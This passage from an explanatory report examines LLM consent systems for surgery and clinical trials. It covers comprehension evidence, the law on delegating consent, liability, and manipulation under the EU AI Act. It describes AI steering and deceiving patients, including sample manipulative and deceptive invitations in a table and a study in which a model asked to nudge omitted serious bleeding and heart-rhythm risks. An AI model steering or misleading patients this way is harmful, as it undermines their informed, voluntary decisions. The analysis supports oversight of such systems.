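| Xiao and colleagues | Chatbot with approved answers | Online form | 61% against 46% |
| Savage and colleagues | Rule-based chatbot | Nothing | About 96% passed within two attempts |
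| Carey | ChatGPT-written form, no conversation | Consent without that form | 82.9% against 77.3% |
| **Rated by patients** | | | |
| Ke | RAG system, then consultation | Consultation alone | Equivalent within half a point out of five |
| Gan and colleagues | GPT-4 through a doctor | Surgeon's own answers | Satisfaction with education 4.22 against 3.43 |
| Teasdale and colleagues | GPT-4, simulated | Nothing | 71% felt adequately informed |
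| **Rated by clinicians** | | | |
| Chung and colleagues | ChatGPT plus consultation | Consultation alone | 8.8 against 6.7 out of 10 |
| **No measure of knowledge reported** | | | |
| The ASCO Post | LLM-assisted communication | Standard communication | Lower anxiety, shorter conversations |

Only one of these results comes from a randomised trial that tested what patients knew after a conversation with an LLM, and that trial used a model from the earliest days of ChatGPT. The trial and both of the other comparisons that tested patients' knowledge favoured the AI, so a decent consent system can probably teach patients something, at least when the alternative is ordinary consent or a form. It is still unclear how much they learn, whether they remember it on the day of the operation, and whether they could manage without the consultation.

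Bierer and colleagues list chatbots and comprehension checks as two separate uses of LLMs in consent. A system that combined them would record what each patient understood, and a hospital could collect the same record for conversations led by its staff.

Until then, much of the case for consent systems rests on the quality of their answers. All 18 patient-education studies in the September 2026 review assessed accuracy, mostly by asking experts to score what the LLM wrote. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) found that good answers from a model may do little for the people using it. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some used an LLM, while a control group used any source they liked. When the researchers gave the scenarios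 directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

Part of the trouble was that users left out symptoms the model needed. This matters less in consent, where the hospital already knows which operation it is proposing. But users also missed the model's correct suggestions, and a patient reading about her knee replacement at home could likewise miss the risk of a blood clot.

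## Who may lawfully obtain consent

The law limits which parts of a consent conversation hospitals and research teams can delegate to software. Software may usually explain a procedure and test whether people have understood it, but almost everywhere a person must accept the patient's or participant's decision. The rules are least clear about answering questions, which is where an LLM can help most.

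### The US rule against delegating to software

The closest thing to an American rule on consent systems is the 2016 guidance on electronic consent, issued jointly by FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the Common Rule. It was written before today's conversational LLMs existed and covers text, video, podcasts and interactive websites. Under the guidance, the investigator (the researcher responsible for the study at a given site) may delegate obtaining consent to someone with suitable education, training and experience, but "cannot delegate authority to obtain informed consent to the electronic system".

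"Obtain" must mean something narrower here than holding the whole conversation, because the same guidance lets software do much of it. An electronic system may present the information a paper form would contain, evaluate whether the participant understands it, and document the decision. The participant may complete this process at home with no investigator present. The investigator apparently has to keep the authority to treat the participant's consent as valid and the responsibility if it isn't.

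So the guidance does not clearly require a researcher to talk with every participant. A participant could read the material, pass a quiz and sign online, as long as she had a real chance to ask the staff questions and someone on the team was responsible for the result. The families who chose Gia, the rule-based chatbot for genetic research, went through a similar process.

The agencies treat their guidance as recommendation except where it cites a specific regulation.

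| What the guidance contains | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The investigator must ensure that valid consent comes before the study | Binding |
| Participants must have enough opportunity to consider whether to join | Binding |
| The IRB must approve the consent materials and any changes to them | Binding |
| Participants must learn whom to contact with questions or after an injury | Binding |
| Anyone who obtains consent for the investigator should be qualified | Recommendation |
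| Participants should be able to use paper instead | Recommendation |
| The IRB should review any quiz questions | Recommendation |
| The investigator cannot delegate authority to software | The agencies' interpretation, with no regulation cited |

A sponsor's lawyer could therefore argue that the ban on delegating to software is only the agencies' opinion, but this argument would probably fail because the regulations themselves require an investigator to obtain consent. An institution that departs from the guidance would still have to satisfy the regulations and persuade its own IRB.

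### Can an LLM answer participants' questions?

The guidance lists several ways to answer questions, including in-person discussion, electronic messages, phone or video calls, and live chat with the investigator or study personnel. The agencies evidently assumed that a human would answer. But these are examples of what researchers may do, and the binding requirement is only that participants get sufficient opportunity to consider the decision. The guidance neither lists LLMs nor expressly excludes them.

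FDA's 2023 guidance on informed consent gives more detail about human delegates, who should know the study and have the training and credentials to address any question about it or about alternative treatments. A current LLM may well know more about the alternatives than many study coordinators, but it has no credentials, and FDA calls the delegate an "individual". FDA also advises IRBs to ask who will conduct the consent discussion. If the discussion won't be face to face, the IRB should consider whether the method used instead communicates effectively, especially when the procedures are complex or the risks are hard to grasp.

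The safest reading is that an LLM may answer questions if participants can also easily reach a person. Researchers must provide a human contact in any case. For questions about participants' rights, FDA recommends a contact outside the research team, because people may hesitate to complain to the staff running their study. A consent system that sent every complaint to the team would defeat that purpose.

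Checking understanding raises fewer legal problems. OHRP and FDA suggest optional questions that show where a participant needs further explanation before signing. The agencies describe these questions as an aid to the investigator, so a passing score does not establish that the consent is valid.

### Why advance approval fits an LLM badly

Under the electronic consent guidance, the IRB must approve whatever participants will "receive and view" during the process. A rule-based chatbot can meet this requirement, but an LLM writes its answers during the study. If 200 people each ask ten questions, the LLM will write 2,000 answers that the IRB has never seen.

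A research nurse's answers don't exist in advance either, but she normally speaks them, so participants have nothing to view. That difference disappears when she uses live chat, because participants then read on-screen text that the IRB has not approved. The guidance allows this. The agencies treat a video as consent material, which the IRB has to see, but they seem to treat the nurse's messages as part of the consent process, for which the IRB needs to know who will hold the conversation and how.

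An LLM fits neither category. An IRB cannot approve its answers as material because they don't exist at the time of review, and it cannot approve them as a conversation because no qualified individual is holding it. IRBs will probably resolve this in different ways, so the same system could be approved at one hospital and rejected at another.

FDA's rule on the "short form" suggests a solution. When a participant cannot read, for example, researchers may present the required information orally and have the participant sign a brief statement that the information was presented. The IRB approves a written summary of what staff will say. A witness must be present for the whole presentation, in person or remotely, and sign both the statement and the summary. The person obtaining consent signs the summary.

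Binding regulation thus already allows approved content to be conveyed in wording that hasn't itself been approved. The base script that Allen and colleagues propose for an LLM would work similarly. A transcript could do part of the witness's job, since it records every answer, but a witness can also interrupt when an answer is wrong. The short form also requires a signature from "the person actually obtaining the consent", so it could be a model for a future rule but doesn't permit an LLM to obtain consent now.

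Updates cause a further problem because researchers need IRB approval before they change consent materials, except to remove an immediate hazard. An IRB may use a quicker procedure for minor changes, but if a supplier updates the LLM without any review, the hospital could be running an unapproved consent process. For websites, which raise a similar problem, the 2016 guidance requires the IRB to keep a copy of the version it approved. An IRB could likewise require a fixed model and archive its instructions and source documents. The IRB would then know which system it had approved, but it would still not know what that system would tell a particular participant.

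FDA's regulations also allow an IRB to observe consent conversations or send someone else to observe them. FDA suggests considering this when the interviewer is relatively inexperienced, as any new consent system would be. In 1978, a national commission warned that observation could strain an IRB's resources and intrude on participants' privacy. Reading an LLM's transcripts would take less effort than sitting in on appointments, but would be just as intrusive.

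### What US officials have added since

Before ChatGPT appeared, federal advisers discussed AI mostly as something to study. In 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised HHS, published *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*. The document concerns projects such as training a model on medical records. Its discussion of consent covers what the form should disclose, such as the risk that someone could identify people in the data after researchers had removed their names.

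SACHRP's list of recommendations, which runs to October 2024, has only one other title about AI. It is also from 2022 and concerns IRB review of research involving AI. HHS terminated the committee, the body best placed to recommend a rule on AI consent, on March 31, 2025.

OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) records a workshop where outside speakers gave their own views. Sara Gerke, a law professor, said that AI could make consent easier to understand by personalising it. She thought it was sometimes unclear whether the Common Rule requires researchers to tell participants about their use of AI, but she recommended telling them anyway. Craig Lipset, an adviser on trial design, replied that some uses, such as finding recruits, are irrelevant to participants. His point doesn't apply to a consent system, because a participant who thinks she is chatting with a nurse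 may trust the answers more readily, or confide more, than she would if she knew she was typing to software.

There is little formal guidance. HHS's *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2025), written with FDA, is a draft for comment. Clinical Leader's *Who Is Responsible When AI Helps Write The Consent Form?* (2026), an article from the ethics-review company BRANY, describes research teams as being in a grey area even when AI only helps draft the form.

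### Trials outside the US

Drug companies that run trials in several countries follow ICH E6(R3), a standard from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the industry. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the EU version, whose principles and main annex took effect on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* is more specific than the American guidance about who should talk to participants. The investigator, or site staff acting for the investigator, should conduct the consent process. Whoever held the discussion then signs the form, where appropriate, to attest that the participant agreed freely, received an accurate explanation and apparently understood it.

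A staff member's signature is worth less as an LLM takes over more of the consent discussion. If the LLM held the discussion, the staff member could sign honestly only after repeating much of it or reading the transcript closely, which would use up some of the time saved. The LLM is a tool, like a video, but it also takes questions, which a video doesn't. And although the guideline lets investigators pass work to outside companies, the consent provision names site staff.

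EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice – Annex 2* (2026), a supplement for trials with remote visits, takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. It allows "interactive methods" for informing participants and supporting their understanding, and remote consent if the investigator confirms the participant's identity. Research teams may offer paper or an in-person meeting, as far as feasible, to people who prefer it. The consent provisions do not mention AI.

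Binding EU law is stricter than either document. The Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 requires a qualified member of the research team to interview the participant, verify during the interview that the participant has understood, and sign the form. In an ordinary EU drug trial, therefore, an LLM can prepare participants for the interview but cannot replace it, even if an ethics committee would approve.

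The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known ethical code for medical research, in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. Under the Declaration, only people with appropriate training and qualifications may conduct research. A physician or another qualified individual must make sure that the potential participant has understood before seeking consent. If the participant depends on the physician, somebody independent of that relationship should ask instead. The Declaration calls for a qualified individual here too, although a patient may well find it easier to refuse an app than her own doctor. The Declaration has no legal force of its own, but ethics committees rely on it heavily.

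### Treatment law in Pennsylvania, the UK and Germany

No IRB approves what a surgeon tells a patient before an ordinary operation, so advance approval is mostly not a problem. The main legal question is whether an explanation from software counts towards the doctor's duty to inform, and the answer depends on where the patient lives.

In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court decided that a physician could not rely on even a trained human assistant's explanation to obtain informed consent. Megan Shinal had discussed the removal of a brain tumour with her neurosurgeon, Steven Toms, but she later asked his physician assistant questions and signed the consent form with the assistant. During the operation Toms perforated an artery, which left her with brain damage and partial blindness. The trial judge told the jury it could consider what Toms's staff had told her. The Supreme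 Court held, by four votes to three, that this instruction was wrong. State law placed the duty to obtain consent on the physician, and the majority described consent as a face-to-face exchange between doctor and patient.

The decision disrupted a very common practice, and legislators changed the law in 2021. Act 61 lets physicians delegate the task to a "qualified practitioner", such as another doctor, a physician assistant or a nurse practitioner, who knows the patient's condition and the procedure. Software does not fit this definition. A Pennsylvania surgeon can presumably still give patients an LLM to use at home, as she might give them a leaflet. If she relied on it alone to disclose the risks of surgery, she would take the same legal risk as Toms, with a weaker argument.

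The UK's leading case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), deals with what patients must know. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her obstetrician did not warn her of a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. This happened, and her son suffered severe injuries. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that patients are aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

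The duty concerns what the patient ends up knowing, so a surgeon could in principle use software to meet part of it. But the court insisted on dialogue and warned against bombarding patients with technical detail. Under the second half of its test, if a patient tells a consent app that she plays the violin for a living and the surgeon receives the transcript, a court could easily find that the surgeon should have known that nerve damage in the hand mattered to her. A surgeon who files transcripts without reading them may therefore be in a worse legal position than one who never receives them.

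Under the General Medical Council's guidance, a doctor who delegates part of the consent process to a trained colleague must still make sure, before treatment, that the patient has received the necessary information and has consented. The guidance also encourages doctors to support the conversation with leaflets and decision aids, and an AI consent system fits more naturally with these aids than with trained colleagues. Although the guidance is not statute, a doctor who seriously departs from it can lose the right to practise.

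Germany is the strictest of the three. Under section 630e of its Civil Code, the patient must get an oral explanation from the treating clinician or from someone with the training needed to carry out the procedure. The explanation must be understandable to her and come early enough for her to think the decision over. Written material may only supplement it. If the explanation is inadequate, the consent is invalid.

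A text chatbot doesn't meet the requirement of an oral explanation. An LLM with a voice might, since Germany's Federal Court of Justice has accepted explanations by telephone in simple cases, but it still isn't a person trained to perform the operation. The Berlin hip study would probably satisfy section 630e, because a doctor explained the operation first and then read out and corrected ChatGPT's answers.

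The table applies these rules to an LLM. It involves some judgment, since most of them predate the technology.

| | Explain | Answer questions | Check understanding | Accept the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US research | Permitted if the IRB approves the content | Unclear | Permitted as an aid | Barred under the guidance |
| EU drug trials | Permitted beside the interview, with approved content | Unclear, and never instead of the interview | Permitted as an aid, but staff must verify | Barred |
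| Surgery in Pennsylvania | Permitted as a supplement | Permitted as a supplement | Permitted as an aid | Barred |
| Treatment in the UK | Permitted as support | Unclear if no clinician follows up | Permitted as an aid | Unclear in law, but left to the doctor in professional guidance |
| Treatment in Germany | Barred as the only explanation | Permitted as a supplement | Permitted as an aid | Barred |

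### Who is liable when the system errs

An LLM obtaining consent for knee surgery might tell a patient that blood clots are ten times rarer than they are. If she agrees to the operation and gets a clot, she cannot sue the LLM, because it is not a legal person. Her claim has to be against a doctor, a hospital or a company.

The patient would most likely sue the doctor or hospital, because whoever provides the treatment has the duty to inform her. A wrong figure alone would not win the case. In Pennsylvania she would have to prove that correct information would have been a substantial factor in her decision. In the UK she would generally have to show that she would have avoided the injury if she had known the real risk. In Germany the provider has to prove that it informed her properly, though it may argue that she would have agreed anyway. A complete transcript would be excellent evidence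 for a German hospital if its system had given the right figure, but very damaging if it had not.

Under ICH E6(R3), trial investigators and sponsors remain responsible for work they pass to service providers. US courts have generally held that the federal research rules give participants no right to sue, so an injured participant would have to rely on state law, such as negligence law. FDA can also act without a lawsuit, and its inspectors may examine the consent program's content and each participant's signed form.

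Claims against the developer are harder to predict. A hospital's contract may require the developer to cover the hospital's losses, but the patient is not a party to it. She could sue under product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026.

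Even in the EU, a patient may struggle to win compensation for harm caused by false information. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The knee patient could reply that a consent system's whole function is to explain accurately, whereas a newspaper is just paper with advice printed on it, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that distinction.

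Developers may also try to limit their liability through terms of service. ICH E6(R3) rules this out for trials, where participants should not receive any wording that frees, or seems to free, the research team, its hospital, the sponsor or an outside supplier from liability for negligence. A sponsor that adopted an off-the-shelf chatbot would have to remove any such clause before any participant accepted the terms.

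## Which kinds of influence make consent invalid

A consent system can state every figure accurately and still push people towards a decision. It might describe a study's benefits warmly and its risks flatly, or present a refusal as a missed chance. This is steering, which means shifting a decision by tone, framing, emphasis or omission instead of by accurate and relevant information. US research rules forbid some kinds of influence, but they were written mostly with threats and rewards in mind.

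The Common Rule lets investigators seek consent only in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence" (Code of Federal Regulations, *45 CFR Subtitle A*, 2019). An IRB can waive consent for some low-risk research, but it cannot approve a consent process that drops this requirement. Bard's case for a moratorium is based on this requirement. The regulation doesn't define "coercion" or "undue influence", so IRBs mostly take their definitions from HHS's *The Belmont Report*, the 1979 statement of principles behind the US rules.

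The Belmont Report says that coercion occurs when one person intentionally presents another with an overt threat of harm to obtain compliance. Undue influence has the same aim but works through an excessive or improper "reward or other overture". In its answers to common questions, HHS's Office for Human Research Protections adds that the threat in coercion may be implicit. Its example of coercion is an investigator who tells someone that she will lose access to health services unless she joins the study. Its main example of undue influence is a psychology lecturer who promises extra credit to students who take part, when they have no other way to earn it.

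OHRP also accepts that undue influence can be subtle. Patients may feel obliged to join a study if their own physician is running it, even if nobody has offered them anything. OHRP thinks it is often difficult to draw "a bright line", so it leaves IRBs to judge each case. An IRB might ask whether people will feel rushed or discouraged from seeking advice. FDA takes a similar approach in its 2023 guidance. PRIM&R's *Guidance Document Summary* cites one of FDA's examples, a study that needs extra tissue from surgical patients. Patients could feel pressured if researchers wait until just before the operation to ask.

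Institutions tend to leave out the subtle cases when they teach the rule. *Special Considerations In Obtaining Informed Consent* (2026), a training session by the University of North Carolina's Office of Human Research Ethics, defines undue influence as an excessive or inappropriate offer and illustrates it with large payments and access to scarce services. A researcher who learned only this definition might not think to check a chatbot's tone for undue influence.

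### A system that threatens nobody and offers nothing

Suppose an LLM wrongly tells a patient that she will lose her place at the clinic if she declines a trial. This isn't coercion as the Belmont Report defines it, because no person threatened her or intended to. But she has the same reason to give in as if a researcher had said it.

This gap probably matters little in practice. The binding text requires the investigator to minimise the possibility of coercion, and an investigator can fail to do that without meaning harm. The North Carolina training also defines coercion more broadly, as a "real or perceived threat", which would cover the patient's case.

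Omission is also fairly easy to deal with, because the disclosure rules cover it. Researchers must describe the reasonably foreseeable risks and give people the information a reasonable person would want. The Belmont Report adds that researchers should never withhold information about risks to win people's cooperation. An LLM that leaves out a serious risk therefore breaks the rules, whether or not the omission counts as undue influence. But a platform could satisfy these rules by showing every required fact once, and then let the LLM talk about the benefits for twenty minutes.

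The only words in the definition of undue influence that might cover framing and emphasis are "other overture", and it is a stretch to call a warm tone an overture. But the Code of Federal Regulations requires the consent process to help people understand why they might or might not want to take part. OHRP wants researchers to state known benefits accurately, without exaggeration, and to make clear how uncertain any other possible benefits are. A system that gives nine reasons for joining and one against arguably fails these requirements even if all ten are true.

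An institutional review board (IRB) has grounds to reject an AI system that steers people's decisions about consent, but it has no standard for how much steering is too much. The Belmont Report describes a continuum of influence and says it is impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends.

### One invitation in four forms

Philosophers usually distinguish four kinds of influence that involve neither force nor threats. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant reasons. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, without removing options or making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose. Manipulation works on a person's emotions, biases or weak points in a way that bypasses or distorts her judgment. Deception gives her a false belief.

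Imagine a trial that compares a new drug against blood clots with the usual one after knee surgery. Chance decides which drug each patient gets. In an earlier study, 3 in 100 patients on the new drug had a clot, compared with 5 in 100 on the usual drug, but 4 in 100 had serious bleeding, compared with 2 in 100. A consent system could invite the knee patient, whose mother had a clot, in any of these ways:

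| Form | What the system writes |
| --- | --- |
| Rational persuasion | "The new drug seems to prevent some clots but cause more bleeding, so an even chance of getting it may appeal to you if clots worry you more." |
| Nudge | "Most patients here join, and if you don't, you'll miss the chance to get the new drug." |
| Manipulation | "You told me what a clot did to your mother. Imagine your children watching that happen to you." |
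| Deception | "If you join, your doctor will choose whichever drug is better for you." |

Assuming most patients do join, only the last contains a false statement, so an auditor who checked the conversation for factual errors would pass the other three.

The line between nudging and manipulation is the hardest to draw, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some think manipulation bypasses reason. On that view the nudge is suspect too, though knowing what other patients chose is at least weak evidence of what might be sensible. Others think manipulation tricks a person into a faulty belief, emotion or sense of what matters. The sentence about the children would then be manipulative if it made the patient fear clots more than the evidence warrants. Still others think manipulation is pressure that falls short of a threat. One mention of her children might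 not be much pressure, but an app that brought them up every evening for two weeks would put a lot of pressure on her.

### Researchers disagree about human recruiters too

In 2023 the journal *Trials* published an exchange about whether recruiters may deliberately use techniques from behavioural science. Al, Hey and colleagues argued in *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* that this can be ethical. They pointed out that recruitment problems ended 39% of the terminated trials in a US registry between 2015 and 2017. A trial that ends this way has burdened its participants for little or no benefit to anyone.

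One of their examples is a trial of a programme to help pregnant women stop smoking. A Facebook advertisement appealed to the tendency to follow others by saying that over 2,000 future mothers had already visited the website. The website used loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, by warning women that they might miss out on eight free counselling sessions if they did not enrol. Together with other techniques of this kind, these messages nearly tripled enrolment.

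Al and colleagues argue that nobody makes decisions by deliberation alone, so valid consent cannot require people to do so. They draw on a theory of autonomy in which a decision is still a person's own if she would not reject it after thinking critically about how she reached it. Research ethics often treats a risk as minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life. By analogy, Al and colleagues would presume an influence acceptable if it resembled uncontroversial influences that people routinely meet, such as those in advertisements. They would make exceptions, such as for vulnerable people, and they want more work on which influences qualify before anyone applies the rule. Researchers would also have to tell the ethics committee which techniques they planned to use.

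In *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, Jon Merz (2023), a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that Al et al. assume people ought to join research. He points out that someone who started from the duty to protect people from research risks could equally conclude that committees should promote ways of discouraging them from joining. He thinks both starting points are wrong, as is any method meant to bias people in either direction. Roughly 30% of the people researchers approach decline, and he worries more about studies that report few or no refusals. He also fears that a daily-life test would replace research ethics with the ethics of the marketplace, since advertisers use the tools of propaganda every day.

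Merz seems right about the daily-life test. People expect pressure from advertisers and have learned to discount it, but they don't expect it from a hospital. A patient who would scroll past "you may miss out" on Facebook could take the same words seriously from her surgeon's consent app. The purpose of the influence also matters. The advertisement only got women to visit a website, where they could still read about the trial and decide against it. The warning on the website was meant to get them to enrol.

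Al and colleagues are more convincing when they deny that anyone can decide free of influence. Merz would rather help people decide according to their own values, hopes and tolerance for risk, but that help influences them too. Al and colleagues also make a sensible proposal to disclose influence techniques to the ethics committee. A hospital could easily disclose the instructions it writes for an LLM, but it could not disclose persuasive tendencies that the model had picked up in training if it did not know about them.

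### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act deals with AI influence directly. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break it down into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
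3. The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and so causing them to decide differently.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A consent system in use at a hospital meets the first condition. It could meet the second even if no one intends it to, because the Commission's reading of "purposefully manipulative" includes techniques that a model has learned from its training data. This reading is broader than the Belmont definitions, which assume that someone is trying to obtain compliance. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

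The third condition is met only if the person's ability to make an informed decision is substantially reduced, and a slightly warm tone would not do that. Persuasion remains lawful, and the European Commission distinguishes it from manipulation mainly because persuasion is open, uses accurate information and respects the person's ability to judge. The guidelines also cite consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The nudge in the table might therefore raise a question under Article 5, but the sentence about the children would be much more likely to be prohibited.

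A consent system could meet all four conditions if it played on the knee patient's fear of clots and repeatedly hid the risk of bleeding, and she joined the trial because of this and then bled seriously. The developer might reply that the model had hallucinated. The Commission suggests that incidental false information may fall outside the ban, but mainly where the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts. It lists health as one of those contexts.

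The prohibition usually wouldn't cover less extreme steering. The European Commission wants regulators to read it narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and parts of it as highly subjective. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the article means.

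The harm condition makes Article 5 a poor test of valid consent. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The chatbot falls outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. By the same reasoning, the ban might not cover a hospital that covertly pushed a patient into an operation that went well, even though she had the right to refuse it.

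The Act also makes an exception for medicine. Under *Recital 29*, the ban should not affect medical treatment practices, such as psychological therapy, that follow the law and medical standards, for example by getting explicit consent. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion EU AI Act*, an article on the OECD's AI site, warns that companies might stretch the idea of a therapeutic purpose to justify manipulation. But a hospital could hardly use the exception to defend a manipulative consent conversation, because the exception presupposes valid consent, which the hospital has to get through that conversation.

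EU data protection law is stricter about wording. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organisations must present choices about personal data objectively and neutrally, and European data regulators treat nudging as a breach of the duty of fairness. A consent system would have to ask neutrally whether the hospital may keep a patient's transcript. The AI Act sets no comparable rule for how the system describes the patient's operation.

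### Why doctors recommend operations but should be careful about recommending trials

Patients expect a surgeon to say what she advises, and many would feel abandoned if she refused. A recommendation to join a trial is more suspect, even from the same surgeon.

When a surgeon recommends a knee operation as treatment, her recommendation is evidence that it is the best option, because she knows the patient's knee and has a duty to act in the patient's interest. In a randomised trial, "I recommend that you join" can't normally mean that joining will get the patient better treatment, but a patient with the therapeutic misconception may well hear it that way. The Belmont Report similarly distinguishes patients, who put themselves in a clinician's hands for care they need, from research volunteers, who take on risks they could avoid. It suggests that volunteers may want to know considerably more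 about those risks.

Doctors' advice also seems to influence patients strongly. Al and colleagues cite a survey of women who attended an information meeting about a breast cancer prevention trial. Those whose physician advised them to join were 13 times more likely to do so than those whose physician advised against it. Some of that gap must reflect good advice, since physicians presumably discouraged women for whom the trial was unsuitable. But a patient may also fear that refusing will harm her care, and the physician may have a financial or professional interest in the trial. Al and colleagues would rule out finder's fees for recruiting patients and have researchers reassure patients that refusing will not affect their care.

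The contrast between research and ordinary care is not absolute. A trial may be the only way for a patient with a rare disease to get a promising treatment, and a doctor could reasonably encourage her to consider it. Hospitals may also earn money from operations, so recommendations in ordinary care are not always free of financial interest.

A consent system for surgery can pass on the surgeon's recommendation and reasons, as long as it makes clear that they are the surgeon's. It should not add its own recommendation. A system for research has less to pass on. If someone asks whether to join a study, it can set out what might count for and against joining in their case, then refer them to a person, ideally one with no stake in enrolment.

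### How persuasive may a consent system be?

On the strictest view, the consent conversation should be neutral. This fits research well, and the North Carolina training similarly advises human recruiters to "invite rather than persuade". But no wording is perfectly neutral. "Three in 100 patients had a clot" and "97 in 100 had no clot" state the same fact but may leave different impressions. Some information also has to come first, and the Common Rule requires researchers to begin with what is most likely to help people decide, so they have to choose what to emphasise.

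A standard of balance is more practical. An IRB could require the system to present risks and benefits in the same format, frame figures both positively and negatively, and give reasons against joining whenever it gives reasons to join. Balance would still be hard to maintain in a long conversation in which the patient asks only about benefits. The system would have to raise the risks itself, which some patients would find irritating.

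A second standard would require an AI to be no more persuasive than a human. Allen and her colleagues proposed a version of this for research consent. It avoids holding software to a standard that no recruiter meets, and researchers could test it by comparing enrolment. But it is hard to choose which human to compare the AI with. Stephen, Matuluko and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide*, analysed 53 recorded conversations from three trials and found 21 of the 93 behaviour-change techniques on a standard list. Many were unobjectionable. The two that appeared in every conversation involved giving information about consequences, which recruiters have to do anyway.

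Patients who joined had heard about as many techniques as those who declined, an average of 6.8 against 6.4. Prompts and cues appeared in 84% of the conversations with people who joined and 38% of those with people who declined. This gap may partly reflect how one trial's staff talked rather than whether prompts and cues work, because that trial supplied 21 of the 37 people who joined and none of those who declined.

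The same recordings suggest that human recruiters are a poor model in other ways. Staff scored an average of 27.7 out of 100 on a scale of how well they involved patients in the decision, and they explored patients' preferences in only 17 of the 53 conversations. An AI system could enrol as many people as these recruiters did and help them just as little. Comparing a system with human recruiters is therefore more useful for detecting problems than for setting a target. If a system enrols many more people than trained recruiters do, someone should find out why before it continues.

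The most ambitious standard would allow persuasion towards the person's own values. If the knee patient has said that she dreads bleeding more than clots, the system could tell her that this is a reason to hesitate about the trial. Wilkinson and Levy's argument about scaffolding and Merz's alternative to behavioural techniques both support this kind of help. Recruiters can learn some of this. Mills, Blazeby and colleagues, in *Training recruiters to randomized trials to facilitate recruitment and informed consent*, found that trained recruiters explored and addressed patients' treatment preferences more consistently than untrained ones. Untrained recruiters were likely to accept a patient's first preference without asking why, so they could miss a misunderstanding behind it.

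But that training was also meant to help recruitment, and a conversation about values can easily steer the patient's decision. Asking "How important is it to you to help future patients?" before describing the trial prepares her to say yes, while first asking how she feels about extra hospital visits prepares her to say no. An LLM could also infer her values from a few remarks and then argue from them with too much confidence. To limit these risks, a hospital could have patients write down what matters to them before the conversation, let them correct the record of their values, and require the system to point out where those values count against the proposal as well as for it.

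This third standard suits surgery better than research, because the surgeon is already supposed to pursue the patient's interests and can check the result when talking with the patient. Research teams need participants, so balance is the safer rule for what the system writes in research. The system could still help people apply their values when they ask, but it should not search for a value that would get them to enrol.

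## Does AI steer people's decisions?

Recent experiments have found that AI can strongly steer people's decisions when instructed to. It is much less clear whether a consent system would steer people if it were instructed only to explain a study and answer questions.

The closest evidence comes from *Algorithmic nudging for clinical trial participation* (Rudra, Balke and colleagues, 2026), which SciBiome summarises. The researchers had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts for a first-in-human cancer trial: one standard, one strictly neutral, and one that subtly nudged readers towards joining. They compared the texts on voluntariness, risks and discomforts, potential benefits, and scientific and social value.

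The most serious difference was that the nudged text left out the risks of bleeding and QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm that can be fatal. The standard and neutral texts disclosed both. The nudged text also stressed reversibility, which makes the remaining risks sound temporary, and played up the contribution to science. It emphasised intensive monitoring, which can sound like a benefit, although doctors monitor people closely in such a trial because nobody yet knows how safe the drug is. All this affects voluntariness too, even if the text says joining is optional, because a patient can't knowingly accept a risk of bleeding that nobody has told her about.

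The omissions in this case break the disclosure rules, and a reviewer with a list of the trial's known risks would catch them in minutes. SciBiome understates them by presenting the case as showing how much can change without altering a single fact. A text that nudged readers but named every risk would be harder for an ethics committee to catch.

Rudra and colleagues asked for the nudge, so their study shows what ChatGPT-5 will write on request, not what it does by default. The standard text is mildly reassuring, since it disclosed both risks without being told to be neutral. But three texts about one trial can't show how often a model omits something, because an LLM may write a different text each time it gets the same prompt. The study also had no participants, so it doesn't show whether the nudge would have changed anyone's decision.

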